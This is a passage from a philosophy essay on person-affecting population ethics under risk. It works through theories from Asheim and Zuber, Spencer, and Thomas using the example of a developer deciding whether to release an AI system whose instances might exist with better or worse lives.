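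The conclusion is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Gustafsson and colleagues admit in a footnote that "Expected Total Utilitarianism" is strictly an improper label, because their result leaves the critical level and the transformation of welfare as open as Spears and Zuber did. But the axioms jointly rule out more than any of them does alone. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of a welfare level of 1 or 0, and we can choose whether they get the same outcome or opposite outcomes. Each axiom on its own allows an egalitarian to prefer that they get the same outcome, but the axioms together require indifference.

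### A rule that isn't a plain sum

Asheim and Zuber's rule from the previous section lies outside this family. It lines up possible beings from worst off to best off, spaced by their chances of existing, and gives less weight to those further along. Asheim and Zuber derive it from seven axioms in *Evaluating intergenerational risks* (2016), a later version of their paper. They assume a complete, transitive and continuous ranking and a critical level. They also assume that adding the same worst-off individual to two options leaves their ranking unchanged. They assume the same for a best-off individual, but only when the two options have the same expected number of people. Finally, they assume that extra lives at any given level have only bounded importance.

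The key axiom is a dominance principle for comparing two such lines. If they have the same length, and the first is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere, the first option is better. The resulting score is

W = ∫₀^ν e^(−δρ) [u(x(ρ)) − u(c)] dρ

where ν is the expected number of people, x(ρ) is the welfare of whoever occupies point ρ, u is an increasing function and δ is the rate at which the weight falls. As δ approaches zero, the score becomes a critical-level sum.

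The rule satisfies Spears and Zuber's new axiom, since shifting probability towards a better life raises the line. It avoids the conclusion of their theorem because it violates expected utility, and that of the later theorem because it violates statewise dominance. To see how, let the weight halve with each full place on the line, leave welfare untransformed and set c = 0. Two people are certain to exist, and a coin flip determines whether a third person also exists, at welfare level 5.

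| | Heads: the stranger exists | Tails: she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 3, 5, 7 (score 7.25) | 2, 10 (score 7) |
| Second option | 2, 5, 10 (score 7) | 3, 7 (score 6.5) |

The first option has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands. But before the toss, both options contain possible lives at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, each with a chance of one half, so the rule ranks them equally. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge the related difficulty that, under their rule, the right choice today can depend on what would have happened in states that never came about, so plans made before an uncertainty is resolved may look wrong afterwards.

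The rule does avoid both the Very Sadistic Conclusion and Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population with excellent lives, some enormous population with lives barely worth living is better. It may also seem to help the person-affecting theorist once we count people other than the instances. When we applied it to the instances alone, C beat A. If we add eight billion humans who are certain to exist at level 50, with the same rate of reduction, then compared with the system never running, A scores −14,836, B −13,847 and C −21,272. B is therefore better than A, and C is now worse than A.

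But the reason isn't one she would give. An instance at level 5 ranks among the worst off and moves eight billion better-off people into positions with less weight, so adding it counts as a loss even though its life is worth living. The critical level here is almost 50. If the humans were at level 3, adding instances or improving the instances' lives would count as a gain, but an extremely small one.

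A deeper mismatch is that Asheim and Zuber treat one person's lives in two possible futures as the lives of two different people. In that framework, we can't distinguish improving a being's life from replacing the being with a better-off one, so we can't state a narrow person-affecting view.

### Impossibility theorems for risky options

Arrhenius and Stefánsson extend the total, average and critical-level views to risk in the same way, and find that all three then face a risky version of a problem they avoid under certainty. Critics of the total view therefore may not do better by starting from a different theory of population.

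The critical-level view leads to the Risky Repugnant Conclusion. With a critical level of 5, 1,000 instances at level 100 score 95,000. A gamble with a 99% chance of a million instances at level 1 and a 1% chance of five million at level 100 has an expected score of 790,000. On this view, the gamble is better, although it will almost certainly produce the kind of population that the critical level was meant to exclude. Any theory that puts no upper limit on the value of a population has the same problem, because a good enough possible outcome can outweigh any chance of a terrible one short of certainty.

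Arrhenius and Stefánsson also show that uncertainty doesn't resolve the older paradoxes. One paradox uses three conditions. First, a population with equal welfare is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off. Second, enough extra people can make up for a slight fall in welfare. Third, some number of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. Applying the second condition repeatedly takes us from excellent lives to lives barely worth living, which contradicts the third. The contradiction remains if we put each population into a gamble with the same outcome in all other states, because statewise dominance ranks the gambles in the same order as the populations.

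This paradox needn't trouble person-affecting theorists, who deny that extra people make up for a fall in welfare. Thornley presents a harder one in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*. It builds on a theorem by Arrhenius with five conditions, only two of which compare populations of different sizes. Roughly, the first is that adding good lives is at least as good as adding certain bad ones. The second is that adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones. Both should appeal to someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry.

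Arrhenius's original theorem assumes that we can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Someone might deny this because no extension of an oyster's mildly pleasant life, however long, would make it as good as the composer Haydn's. Thornley avoids this objection by using small steps in risk instead. Even if no number of small benefits to others could make up for one person's loss of autonomy, enough of them could surely make up for a minuscule increase in the risk of that loss, such as one in a million. A million such increases make the loss certain. By transitivity, the benefits to others make up for that too, so the theorem's contradiction still follows.

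### What a person-affecting theorist can give up

Narrow views conflict with anonymity. If one release would create instances at level 8 and another would create the same number of different instances at level 5, anonymity and Strong Pareto together make the first release better, but on a narrow view it is better for no one. Rejecting anonymity blocks the theorems of Spears and Zuber and of Gustafsson and colleagues as stated, but leaves narrow views facing the non-identity problem. It also doesn't remove every difficulty, since Arrhenius and Stefánsson describe anonymity as only a simplifying assumption in their own results.

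A wide theorist can keep anonymity. She could instead deny that there is a critical level, but that would be odd, since she thinks that adding a happy person never makes things better or worse. Her view implies too many critical levels. If a release at level 5 and a release at level 8 are each exactly as good as no release, then by transitivity they are as good as each other, yet the release at 8 is plainly better. She has to give up either transitivity or the claim that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good".

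Giving up the second claim means giving up completeness, the assumption that any two options are comparable. Gustafsson and colleagues mention work that replaces the single critical level with a range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, welfare counts at face value, and one option is better than another if and only if it scores higher at every level in the range. B is then better than A by 1,200 at every level. C's advantage over A falls from 1,200 at level 0 to −1,200 at level 10, so neither is better. If the instances' lives were at −5, C would be worse than A at every level. These are the verdicts she wanted, and they don't depend on the instances being at exactly level 5.

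The difficulty appears when C also harms someone. Suppose C costs existing people 500 units of welfare. Its advantage over A now runs from 700 to −1,700, so C is still not worse than A. Although the extra happy lives can't make C better than A, they can prevent any harm smaller than 1,200, the full benefit the total view would credit to them, from making C worse. If the extra lives can neutralize a serious harm in this way, it is hard to maintain that adding them does nothing good.

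Incomparability also allows money pumps, which Gustafsson and colleagues warn are sequences of acceptable-looking trades that leave someone worse off. The developer could move from A to C, since neither is better, and then, for the same reason, from C to a version of A in which existing people lose 100 units. The result is worse than staying with A. Gustafsson and colleagues also object that if outcomes with different people are incomparable, preventing large temperature increases isn't better than allowing them. This objection is strongest against narrow views. A wide view can still compare outcomes with different people when the number of people is the same, although real climate policies change the number too.

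Giving up completeness also doesn't solve Thornley's paradox, which never assumes it. A wide theorist who finds the five conditions attractive therefore has to reconsider transitivity. Thornley reports that some philosophers deny transitivity, but describes this as at best a radical upheaval in our thinking about value and practical rationality, and at worst the denial of a logical truth. The wide theorist could instead drop the idea of a single ranking and let what we ought to do depend on which options are available, as necessitarians do. She would then face the objection about added options that Greaves raises against necessitarians.

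## Counting only the uncertainty the decision-maker does not control

Whether the developer's system ever runs depends partly on other people, such as a regulator who may refuse it, and partly on the developer's own decisions. Lixiang, who commented on Lemien's draft, called the first kind of uncertainty non-causal and the second kind causal, and suggested discounting only for the first. A person-affecting theorist can adopt this as a rule and weight the instances' interests only by the chances outside the developer's control. Under that rule, the developer may have a reason to improve the instances' lives but none to make them more likely to exist.

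Suppose the regulator has a 0.4 chance of approving the system if the developer leaves things alone. Option C raises the chance to 0.64 because the developer pays for a stronger application. The extra 0.24 is the developer's own doing, so the theorist ignores it and gives the instances a weight of 0.4 under every option. Her rule is

F = r(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where r is the fixed weight and wᵢ is the welfare that being i would have under the option if it existed. Option A scores 0.4 × 1,000 × 5 = 2,000. Option B, which raises each instance's welfare to 8, scores 3,200. Option C scores 2,000, the same as A.

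These are the results the theorist wanted. The rule also works for the case of the two hosting companies. If a coin toss decides which of two sets of 1,000 beings might run, each set gets a weight of 0.2, and A still scores 2,000.

The size of r can change how A, B and C rank only if they affect someone other than the instances. If B reduces existing people's welfare by 1,000 units, it is worth doing at a weight of 0.4, where the instances' weighted gain is 1,200, but not at 0.3, where it is 900. So the theorist has to say exactly where the weight comes from.

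### Bad lives and unlikely benefits

Suppose each instance's welfare would be −5. A and C now both score −2,000, so the rule gives the developer no reason to choose A over C, even though C would produce 240 more miserable minds on average. It also gives the developer no reason to cut the chance of release from 0.4 to 0.01, because the score would still be −2,000. The rule therefore fits the part of the procreation asymmetry about happy lives, but not the part about miserable ones.

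An obvious fix is to keep the fixed weight for good lives but count bad lives at their actual probability under each option. Option A then scores −2,000, option C scores −3,200, and cutting the chance to 0.01 scores −50.

With this repair, one bad life in a thousand can give the developer a reason not to promote a release that would otherwise go well. Suppose 999 of the instances would have lives at 5 and one would have a life at −5. The good lives contribute 1,998 under both A and C, but the bad life contributes −2 under A and −3.2 under C, so C is worse than A. The same difficulty arises for a single person in Thomas's example of Eve, whose life would be wonderful unless a coin landed on its edge.

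Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, doubts that anything justifies treating good and bad lives differently. He considers restricting the person-affecting idea to "positive" value, but finds both the distinction and the restriction mysterious. The theorist can answer that a miserable being will exist to complain, while an uncreated happy one won't. This explains why bad lives should count at their actual probability, but not why good lives should count at a probability that may be outdated.

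That second feature causes a problem even when every life is good. Suppose an option raises the instances' welfare from 5 to 8, lowers existing people's total welfare by 1,000 and, as a side effect, cuts the chance of release to 0.01. Its score is 3,200 − 1,000 = 2,200, which beats A's 2,000. Yet on average only ten instances would run, and their combined gain would be 30. Existing people would bear their loss for a benefit that will almost certainly never reach anyone.

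If the option cuts the chance to zero, the rule has no welfare to multiply. We could assign zero welfare to beings who never exist, but then ensuring that no instance runs scores zero, while leaving a one-in-a-million chance of release at level 5 scores 2,000. The theorist wanted a rule under which changes in the probability of good lives don't affect the score, but under this one the final drop to zero still does.

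### The lowest chance on offer

So far the developer could influence the regulator but not stop the release. In practice, a developer can usually cancel its own system. Option D is to cancel, which leaves no chance of release.

One way to find the part of the chance that the developer doesn't control is to take the lowest probability of release across all its options. It can't push the chance below that figure, whatever it does. With only A, B and C available, the lowest probability is 0.4, and the rule works as intended. (The lowest probability isn't always the chance that a being would exist whichever option the developer chose, since that depends on whether the same events would lead to release under each.)

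Once D is available, the lowest probability is zero, so A, B, C and D all score zero. Improving the instances' lives adds nothing to the score, even if the developer doesn't intend to cancel. This is Greaves's objection to necessitarianism again, and it applies to any developer that controls its own servers. An option that lowers the probability without eliminating it reduces the scores in proportion. If the developer could postpone the project and leave a 0.1 chance of release, B's advantage over A would fall from 1,200 to 300. If B made existing people worse off by 500, it would be worth doing only if the developer couldn't postpone.

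The theorist might reply that D is irrelevant to the choice between A and B, and that we should compare options two at a time, using the lower probability in each pair. But suppose again that B leaves existing people worse off by 500. B beats A by 700. The instances have no weight in comparisons with D, so A ties with D, and D beats B by 500. So the developer can't rank the three options from best to worst.

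### Forecasting one's own choice

Someone might think it extreme to give the instances no weight just because the developer could cancel, when it probably won't. They might think the weight should instead reflect the developer's own estimate of how likely it is to go ahead.

Take a simpler choice. The developer can apply for approval, with a 0.4 chance of success, or cancel. Let x be its confidence that it will apply, so the instances' weight is 0.4x, and count cancelling as zero. If the instances' welfare would be 5 and applying would cost existing people 500, applying scores

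2,000x − 500

At x = 0.9 this is 1,300, and at x = 0.1 it is −300. Two developers with identical systems and identical regulators would get opposite advice because one was more confident that it would apply. Following the advice would also make each developer more confident in its initial leaning, so that leaning would determine the outcome.

When the lives are bad, the advice keeps changing. Suppose the instances' welfare would be −5 and applying would benefit existing people by 500, so that applying scores 500 − 2,000x. If the developer is fairly sure it won't apply, with x at 0.1, applying scores 300 and the developer has a reason to apply. As it becomes more confident that it will apply, x rises, and at 0.9 the score is −1,300. The developer then turns against applying, x falls, and the score becomes positive again. The two options tie only when x is exactly 0.25, and a developer that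 is one-quarter confident of applying hasn't made a decision.

Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, call this feature Decision Dependence: what you ought to do, in light of your beliefs, depends on what you believe you will do. On his website, Hare says the paper is really against theories that have this feature.

The trouble arises partly because x is a forecast of something the developer is supposed to decide. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, contrasts predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. You expect to lose in both cases, but you have settled the question yourself only in the second. A developer that is still deliberating can't treat its own choice as a fact to discover.

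The developer's later choices are different because it can't settle them today. A forecast of how its board will vote next year seems as legitimate as a forecast of the regulator's decision. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends a limited version of this idea. It argues that we should take account of the predictable ways in which we are liable to go wrong, but that there are limits to using such predictions as grounds for a choice. Its opening example is a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track.

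But if forecasts of later choices count, the uncertainty that the decision-maker controls changes over time. Suppose the original 0.4 is the product of a 0.5 chance that the board votes for release and a 0.8 chance that the regulator then agrees. Today, neither is up to the developer, so the weight is 0.4 and B is worth 1,200 more than A. On the day of the vote, the board's decision is the developer's own choice. If we ignore uncertainty about that choice, only the regulator's 0.8 remains, and B's advantage doubles to 2,400 even though nobody has learned anything new about the system, the regulator or the board.

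### Choices that justify or condemn themselves

The remaining candidate avoids forecasts by basing the weight on the option the developer actually chooses, whatever the developer believed beforehand. This extends actualism to uncertain cases. In *Axiological actualism*, Parsons (2002) defends the actualist way of ranking outcomes, which he calls the actuality principle, and argues that it explains the procreation asymmetry.

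The instances have a weight of 0.4 if the developer applies and zero if it cancels. Cancelling always scores zero, and applying scores as follows.

| | If the developer applies | If the developer cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at 5, applying costs others 500 | 1,500 | −500 |
| Lives at −5, applying benefits others 500 | −1,500 | 500 |

In the first row, whichever option the developer chooses turns out to be the better one. If it applies, applying beats cancelling by 1,500, and if it cancels, cancelling beats applying by 500. In the second row, the developer should always have made the other choice. If it applies, the miserable instances count, so it should have cancelled. If it cancels, those instances never exist, so it should have applied for the sake of everyone else.

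Philosophers knew of this pattern from cases without risk. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, uses it against the view in the table, which he calls strong actualism. On this view, we judge every option by how it affects the people who actually exist. Someone facing two self-condemning options is "weakly fated" to do what she ought not to do. She could do the right thing, but she knows that whichever option she takes will be wrong.

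Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that it is not in itself paradoxical for an act's rightness or wrongness to depend on whether we perform it. He is troubled by self-condemning cases, in which the agent acts wrongly whatever they do. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, calls these cases variance dilemmas to distinguish them from ordinary dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. A variance dilemma always has a right option, but it is always one the agent does not take.

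The repair for bad lives would deal with the second row of the table, since it would count the misery at its full 0.4 whether or not the developer applied. But even when every life is good, choosing an option can make it wrong. In one of Gustafsson's examples, we can have Alice alone at welfare 3, Alice at 2 with Bob at 5, or Alice at 4 with Bob at 1. If we choose the first option, only Alice counts, and the third is right because it gives her 4. If we choose the third, Bob counts too, and the second is right because its total welfare is 7 rather than the third's 5.

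Hare also describes weak actualism, which judges each option by the beings who would exist if we chose that option. Each option then has a fixed standard that doesn't depend on which option we actually choose. But in the second row of the table, applying falls short of its standard by 1,500 and cancelling falls short of its standard by 500, so both are wrong whatever the developer does, and the variance dilemma has become an ordinary one.

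### Keeping one kind and rejecting the other

Spencer responds by accepting that a choice can be permissible only if someone makes it, while denying that a choice can be permissible only if no one makes it. He thinks the first kind of choice also occurs outside population ethics. Suppose you are choosing between living in Glad City and Town. If you move to the city, you will come to prefer it, but if you move to the town, you will be indifferent between them. If what is prudent depends on the preferences you actually have, moving to the town is permissible only if you do it.

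His case against the second kind rests on a principle he calls Stability, which says that a fact can't make an option permissible to choose if the fact would no longer hold once you chose that option. He draws an analogy with belief. Suppose the evidence suggests that I would be a good politician, but believing this about myself would be strong evidence that I wouldn't be. It seems that I'm not permitted to believe it, no matter how likely it is when I don't believe it.

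He applies this principle in his own view, stable actualism. If some option is best both given the choice actually made and given that the option itself is chosen, then only such options are permissible. Suppose that whenever A would lead to release, C would too. If the developer chooses A, the instances that run would also have run under C, so the two options tie. If it chooses C, part of the instances' chance of existing is due to C, and C beats A by 1,200 when their welfare is 5. The developer may therefore choose either option, but if it chooses C, choosing A would have been wrong. When the instances' welfare is −5, C loses to A by 1,200 if chosen, so C is never permissible.

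This is close to what the person-affecting theorist wanted, but she wanted there to be no reason to choose C over A when the lives are good. On Spencer's view, there is an obligation to create happy beings, but only people who create them have it, so nobody ever violates it. He thinks the procreation asymmetry requires nothing more. In support, he argues that, looking back, we should be glad if we created a happy person but have nothing to regret if we didn't.

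Bykvist worries that such a theory can't guide anyone. To know whether an act is right, you would first have to know whether you will do it, and by then there is no point in deliberating. Spencer accepts that deliberation can't always identify the permissible options, but he thinks it is enough that it can rule out every option that would be wrong if chosen. You then just pick from what remains, as you would in the position of Buridan's ass, between two equally good bales of hay.

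This reply works for A and C but not for the second row of the table, where each option would be wrong if chosen and stable actualism gives no verdict. Spencer offers two ways to complete his view. On hardline actualism, both options are wrong. On hierarchical actualism, the developer should minimise regret, the amount by which an option falls short of the best alternative, judged as if the developer had chosen that option. Applying falls short by 1,500 and cancelling by 500, so the developer should cancel.

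That seems right, but only because the benefit to others is small. Suppose applying would benefit existing people by 1,200 instead of 500. Applying would score 1,200 − 2,000 = −800 if chosen, so its regret is 800. The regret of cancelling is 1,200, because the miserable instances don't count if the developer cancels, and existing people miss out on the whole benefit. Hierarchical actualism therefore requires the developer to apply, although the expected suffering exceeds the benefit. In cases like this one, it permits applying when the expected suffering is up to twice the benefit to others.

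Daniel Cohen defends strong actualism itself. According to Campbell and Kaczmarek's *The Parent Trap* (2025), he replies that wrongness can come in degrees and that someone who doesn't know which option will be right should choose the one with the least expected wrongness. In the original second row, that would presumably mean cancelling. Campbell and Kaczmarek agree that this may give the agent some guidance, but are still troubled that she knows her act will be objectively wrong and the alternative right.

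### An unacceptable option that creates a duty

Campbell and Kaczmarek's own objection applies to strong, weak and completed stable actualism. In the example, Wilma can stay childless, have a child called Pebbles whose life will be miserable, or first have an expensive and painful treatment so that Pebbles's life will be happy.

| | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | – |
| Have Pebbles without treatment | 12 | −1 |
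| Have Pebbles after treatment | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, only her welfare counts, and she acts wrongly because she would have had 12 if she had Pebbles without the treatment. If she has Pebbles without the treatment, both of them count, and she again acts wrongly because their total is 11, when it would have been 12 with the treatment. She can avoid acting wrongly only by having the treatment and a happy child, which leaves her 8 worse off than if she had stayed childless.

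The procreation asymmetry was meant to rule out duties like this. Campbell and Kaczmarek point out that the duty arises only because Wilma has another option that she ought not to take. A developer would be in the same position if it could cancel a system, release it cheaply with instances whose lives are bad, or spend heavily to make their lives good. Having the cheap option could oblige the developer to release the expensive version.

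Counting bad lives at their actual probability doesn't help. Even if Pebbles's −1 counts when Wilma stays childless, having Pebbles without treatment totals 11 against Wilma's 10, so staying childless is still wrong.

Campbell and Kaczmarek consider whether Wilma's duty comes only from ignoring her right to put herself first. They reply that the result is just as odd if you choose for her and your own welfare isn't at stake. They also try two new completions of stable actualism that let Wilma stay childless. The simpler one permits every option whenever none is stably best. But both completions permit someone to create a person in extreme misery for a slight benefit to the parent, which is even harder to accept.

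### Choices made in stages

Release decisions usually come in stages, and following strong actualism in such decisions can harm the only people it counts. Gustafsson gives a two-stage case that fits the developer's situation well. Alice is an existing person, and Bob is an instance that may never run. If the developer stops now, Alice has welfare 2. If it continues, it can later either run Bob, which gives Alice 1 and Bob 7, or stop, which gives Alice 3.

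If the developer continued, it would later run Bob, because he would then be actual and the total of 8 would beat Alice's 3. The developer therefore expects continuing to leave Alice with 1. Stopping now gives her 2, so it stops. Bob never exists, and Alice is the only one who counts. But she would have had 3 if the developer had continued and then stopped, and Bob wouldn't have existed in that case either.

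A strong actualist could tell the developer not to forecast its later choice and to start on the best plan it could follow. That solves this case, because the developer would continue with the aim of stopping later. Gustafsson finds that it fails in a staged version of his earlier example. Stopping now gives Alice 3. If the developer continues, it must later either give Alice 2 and Bob 5 or give Alice 4 and Bob 1. If it will actually stop now, only Alice counts, and the best plan for her is to continue and give her 4. But once it had continued, Bob would count too, and the developer ought to choose the outcome with the higher total, which would leave Alice with 2 instead of the 3 she would have had if it had stopped at once.

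## Comparing the options state by state

Under both fixed weights and actualism, we try to settle how much the instances count before comparing the options. Thomas instead compares the options two at a time and asks, in each state, who would exist under both. His theory, presented in a 2019 talk, is still the most detailed attempt to extend the procreation asymmetry to uncertain cases. It combines a set of principles that turn any risky choice into a risk-free one with a theory of what to do when there is no risk.

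### Turning risky choices into risk-free ones

Each of the three principles gives a condition under which we ought to treat two choices alike. If the condition holds and we ought to take the first option in one choice, we ought to take the first option in the other.

Personwise Supervenience is about one person's outcomes across the states. In this version of Thomas's example, which uses numbers instead of his letters, a fair coin determines Adam's welfare, and everyone else's outcomes stay the same.

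| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: Adam under Act 1 | 6 | 2 |
| First choice: Adam under Act 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Second choice: Adam under Act 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Second choice: Adam under Act 4 | 9 | 3 |

In both choices, Adam has a 50% chance of getting 6 under Act 1 and 3 under Act 2, and a 50% chance of getting 2 under Act 1 and 9 under Act 2. Under the principle, we should therefore treat the choices alike. Thomas stresses that these pairs must stay together. If we swapped Adam's outcomes under Act 1 but not under Act 2, the pairs would be 2 with 3 and 6 with 9, and the principle wouldn't apply.

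Statewise Supervenience does the same for different people within one state. Here are two choices as they turn out if the coin lands heads.

| If the coin lands heads | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: Act 1 | 6 | 1 |
| First choice: Act 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Second choice: Act 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Second choice: Act 4 | 8 | 3 |

One person gets 6 instead of 3 and another gets 1 instead of 8, and it makes no difference which of them is Adam. Under Scale Invariance, if we give everyone the same number of clones, and each clone has the same outcome as the person it copies in every state under both acts, we should treat the larger choice like the original one. In all three principles, not existing counts as a possible outcome for a person.

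A narrow theorist can accept all this, because Thomas's principles only allow us to swap people in both options at once. The anonymity axiom behind the theorems that favour the total view lets us swap people in one option while leaving the other unchanged, which erases the difference between helping someone and replacing her. An egalitarian has more reason to object, because Personwise Supervenience makes it irrelevant whether people do well in the same states or in different ones.

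Thomas proves that, given the three principles, a theory's verdicts in risk-free cases determine its verdicts in all risky ones. We can illustrate this by comparing A, which changes nothing, with C, which raises the chance of release from 0.4 to 0.64.

1. Divide the uncertainty into 25 equally likely states. Release happens in 10 of them under A, and in the same 10 plus 6 more under C.
2. Draw a grid with a row for each of the 1,000 instances and a column for each state. In each cell, write what that instance gets under A and what it gets under C.
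3. Personwise Supervenience lets us reorder the cells in a row, and Statewise Supervenience lets us reorder the cells in a column. By combining the two, we can put the cells in any order.
4. Use Scale Invariance to replace each instance with 25 copies. Each original cell now appears 25 times, enough to fill a whole row, so we can rearrange the grid until every row has the same entry from end to end.

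In the final grid, the developer's choice has become a risk-free one about 25,000 possible beings. Of these, 10,000 exist at level 5 under either option, 6,000 exist at level 5 only under C, and 9,000 never exist. Dividing by 25 gives an expected 400 beings who exist under either option and 240 who exist only under C.

The theorem doesn't favour any particular theory of population. If you maximise total welfare when there is no risk, you get the expected total view. If you maximise average welfare instead, you have to maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people. As Thomas points out, that ratio isn't the expected value of anything, so his principles allow violations of expected utility theory.

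### The wide, hard view

For the risk-free part of the theory, Thomas considers cases in which Adam stands for the present generation. Suppose that, at no cost to Adam, we can add Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, who would have a slightly bad one at −1. If we only tried to avoid complaints, we would have to create none of them, since only Abel could complain. Thomas finds this unconvincing and borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. Eve's and Cain's good lives can't require us to create all three people, but they may justify it.

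Suppose that all three would have good lives, but adding them would lower Adam's welfare from 10 to 9. A hard view forbids this, while a soft view permits it if the new lives are good enough. According to Thornley, Thomas works out a view for every combination of soft or hard with narrow or wide. In the talk, Thornley concentrates on the wide, hard view, which he thinks is probably the most popular type.

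To compare options X and Y on this view, suppose that X has at least as many contingent beings as Y. X's advantage is

(N_X − N_Y) + m(a − b) + min(0, (n − m)a)

N_X and N_Y are the total welfare, under X and Y respectively, of the beings who exist under both options. The n beings who exist only under X have average welfare a, and the m beings who exist only under Y have average welfare b. The second term compares equal numbers of contingent beings, as a wide view requires. The third covers the excess beings in the larger group, who count only if their average welfare is below zero. We ought to choose X if the total is positive and Y if it is negative, and we may choose either if it is zero. Under risk, expected numbers and expected welfare replace the actual ones.

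The developer's options compare as follows (B raises the instances' welfare from 5 to 8).

| Comparison | Expected beings under both | Expected beings under one only | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 400, each 3 better off under B | none | B, by 1,200 |
| C against A | 400, no better or worse off | 240 under C, at 5 | either is permissible |
| B against C | 400, each 3 better off under B | 240 under C, at 5 | B, by 1,200 |
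| C against A, with every life at −5 | 400, no better or worse off | 240 under C, at −5 | A, by 1,200 |

These are the verdicts the person-affecting theorist wanted. The view also handles Thomas's coin cases. It allows us to create Eve, who will have a wonderful life unless a coin lands on its edge, because her expected welfare is positive.

In his doctoral thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) gave an equivalent risk-free formula under the name "complex necessitarianism". He first extended it to risk by averaging the scores from each state, but in a footnote he suggests using expected numbers instead for ordinary uncertainty. The two methods can give different verdicts. Suppose C's extra instances would live at level 5, except for a one-in-a-thousand chance that they would all be at −5. If we average the scores, the good states contribute nothing and the bad ones contribute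 −1.2, so the developer must not choose C. If we use expected numbers, there are 240 extra beings at an average of 4.99, so C is permissible.

To get this result, Thomas has to give up statewise dominance. There is no state in which we ought to choose C over A, and there are some in which we ought to choose A over C, yet he permits either choice before the uncertainty is resolved. Someone who finds dominance compelling will think this is a mistake. But if he kept dominance, he would have to forbid almost any act of creation that carries some risk of a bad life.

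The hard part of the view has its own drawback. If C made existing people worse off by a single unit, the developer would have to choose A, however good the extra lives were. Thornley mentions a version in which wonderful future generations will exist only if he endures the small pain of scratching his finger. On hard views he must not scratch it, though a soft view would at least permit him to.

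The formula also relies on averages, so it can rank adding a few bad lives above adding many good ones. Suppose the developer must release one of two systems, whose instances would be entirely different beings. The first would run 1,000 instances at level 8 and another 1,000 at level 1. The second would run 1,000 at level 8 and ten at −1. The averages are 4.5 and about 7.9, so when we compare equal groups of 1,010, the totals are 4,545 for the first system and 7,990 for the second. The developer would have to release the second, although its pattern of welfare differs only in having ten bad lives in place of a thousand good ones. Thomas acknowledges that his formula has this kind of implication and is sympathetic to a defence of it.

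### When release depends on different events

So far, A and B have led to release in the same states. But suppose improving the instances' lives takes another six months, after which a different panel of regulators will decide whether to approve the system. Each panel has a 0.4 chance of approving it, independently of the other.

An instance now has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of existing under both options. On average, 160 instances exist under both and gain a total of 480 from B, while 240 exist only under A and another 240 only under B. On a narrow view, the good lives in those last two groups create no requirement, so B's advantage falls from 1,200 to 480. If the two panels never both approved, nobody would exist under both options and the advantage would be zero.

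The wide view compares the two groups of 240 with each other. The beings who exist only under B are 3 better off than those who exist only under A, which adds 720 and brings the total back to 1,200.

If B also makes existing people worse off by 500, the narrow theorist must choose B when the same panel decides under both options, but A when a separate, independent panel decides under each. Yet each instance has the same prospects in both cases: a 0.4 chance of a life at 8 under B and a 0.4 chance of a life at 5 under A. The narrow view therefore conflicts with Personal Good, the principle that seemed to give person-affecting theorists an uncontroversial reason to choose B.

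The conflict doesn't arise for bad lives, assuming a narrow view counts contingent bad lives in full. Suppose B raised the instances' welfare from −5 to −2. With independent panels, the 160 who exist under both options gain 480, and replacing 240 lives at −5 with 240 at −2 adds 720, so the total is again 1,200.

Wide views can still depend on identity. The figure of 1,200 holds however the instances are matched across options because they all have the same welfare under a given option. Suppose instead that one option would run two instances, at levels 10 and 2, and the other would run a single instance at 5. If the single instance is the same being as the one at 10, the first option is better by 5. If it is the same being as the one at 2, the first option is worse by 3. For software, it may be very unclear which is right. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that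 personal identity is unimportant in morality, and anyone who agrees should be uncomfortable that identity can reverse the choice here.

### Is there a fact about who would have run?

The figure of 160 depends on the assumption that each state determines what both panels would decide. But only one panel will ever meet. If the first panel approves the original system, is there any fact about what the second panel would have decided about the improved one?

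Philosophers discuss this question using a coin example named after Sidney Morgenbesser. Lucky declines to bet on heads, and a coin causally isolated from him then lands heads. *Morgenbesser's Coin* (Loewenstein 2021) reports a consensus that he would have won if he had bet. Many philosophers also think that any plausible explanation of this must appeal to causal independence.

That helps when the developer's choice between A and B doesn't affect how release is decided. If a single vote will go the same way whatever the instances' lives are like, we can hold the result fixed, and 400 expected beings exist under both options. It doesn't help with the two panels, because choosing B changes who votes and when. Even with a single panel, the improvements might change the paperwork, the order of the meeting, and perhaps how someone votes.

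If the decisions are partly a matter of chance, there may be no fact about how the other one would have gone. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that chancy physical processes raise the same problem for the view that an event harms someone to the extent that she would have been better off without it. Some philosophers reply that there is always a fact about how a chance event would have turned out, even if nothing more basic explains that fact.

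Suppose there isn't always such a fact. Hare (2011) argues in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* that what an omniscient, rational being with suitable interests would want you to do can differ from what you have most reason to do. Here, even an omniscient adviser couldn't tell the developer how many instances would exist under both options. A narrow theorist could stipulate that the two decisions count as independent, which gives 480, or that they match as closely as possible, which gives 1,200, but it is hard to see what would make either stipulation correct. A panel's record may show how often it approves systems, but no record can show how often systems approved under one option would also have been approved under the other, because developers only ever take one of the options.

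The wide view gives 1,200 however we fill in the missing facts. This seems a stronger reason to prefer it than the usual non-identity cases, where narrow theorists can accept the counterintuitive conclusion. If they do that here, they still have to say how many beings B benefits.

### Adding a third option

Pairwise comparisons don't always produce a ranking. In one of Thomas's examples, Adam already exists, and God can create Eve and Steve in either of two ways or not at all.

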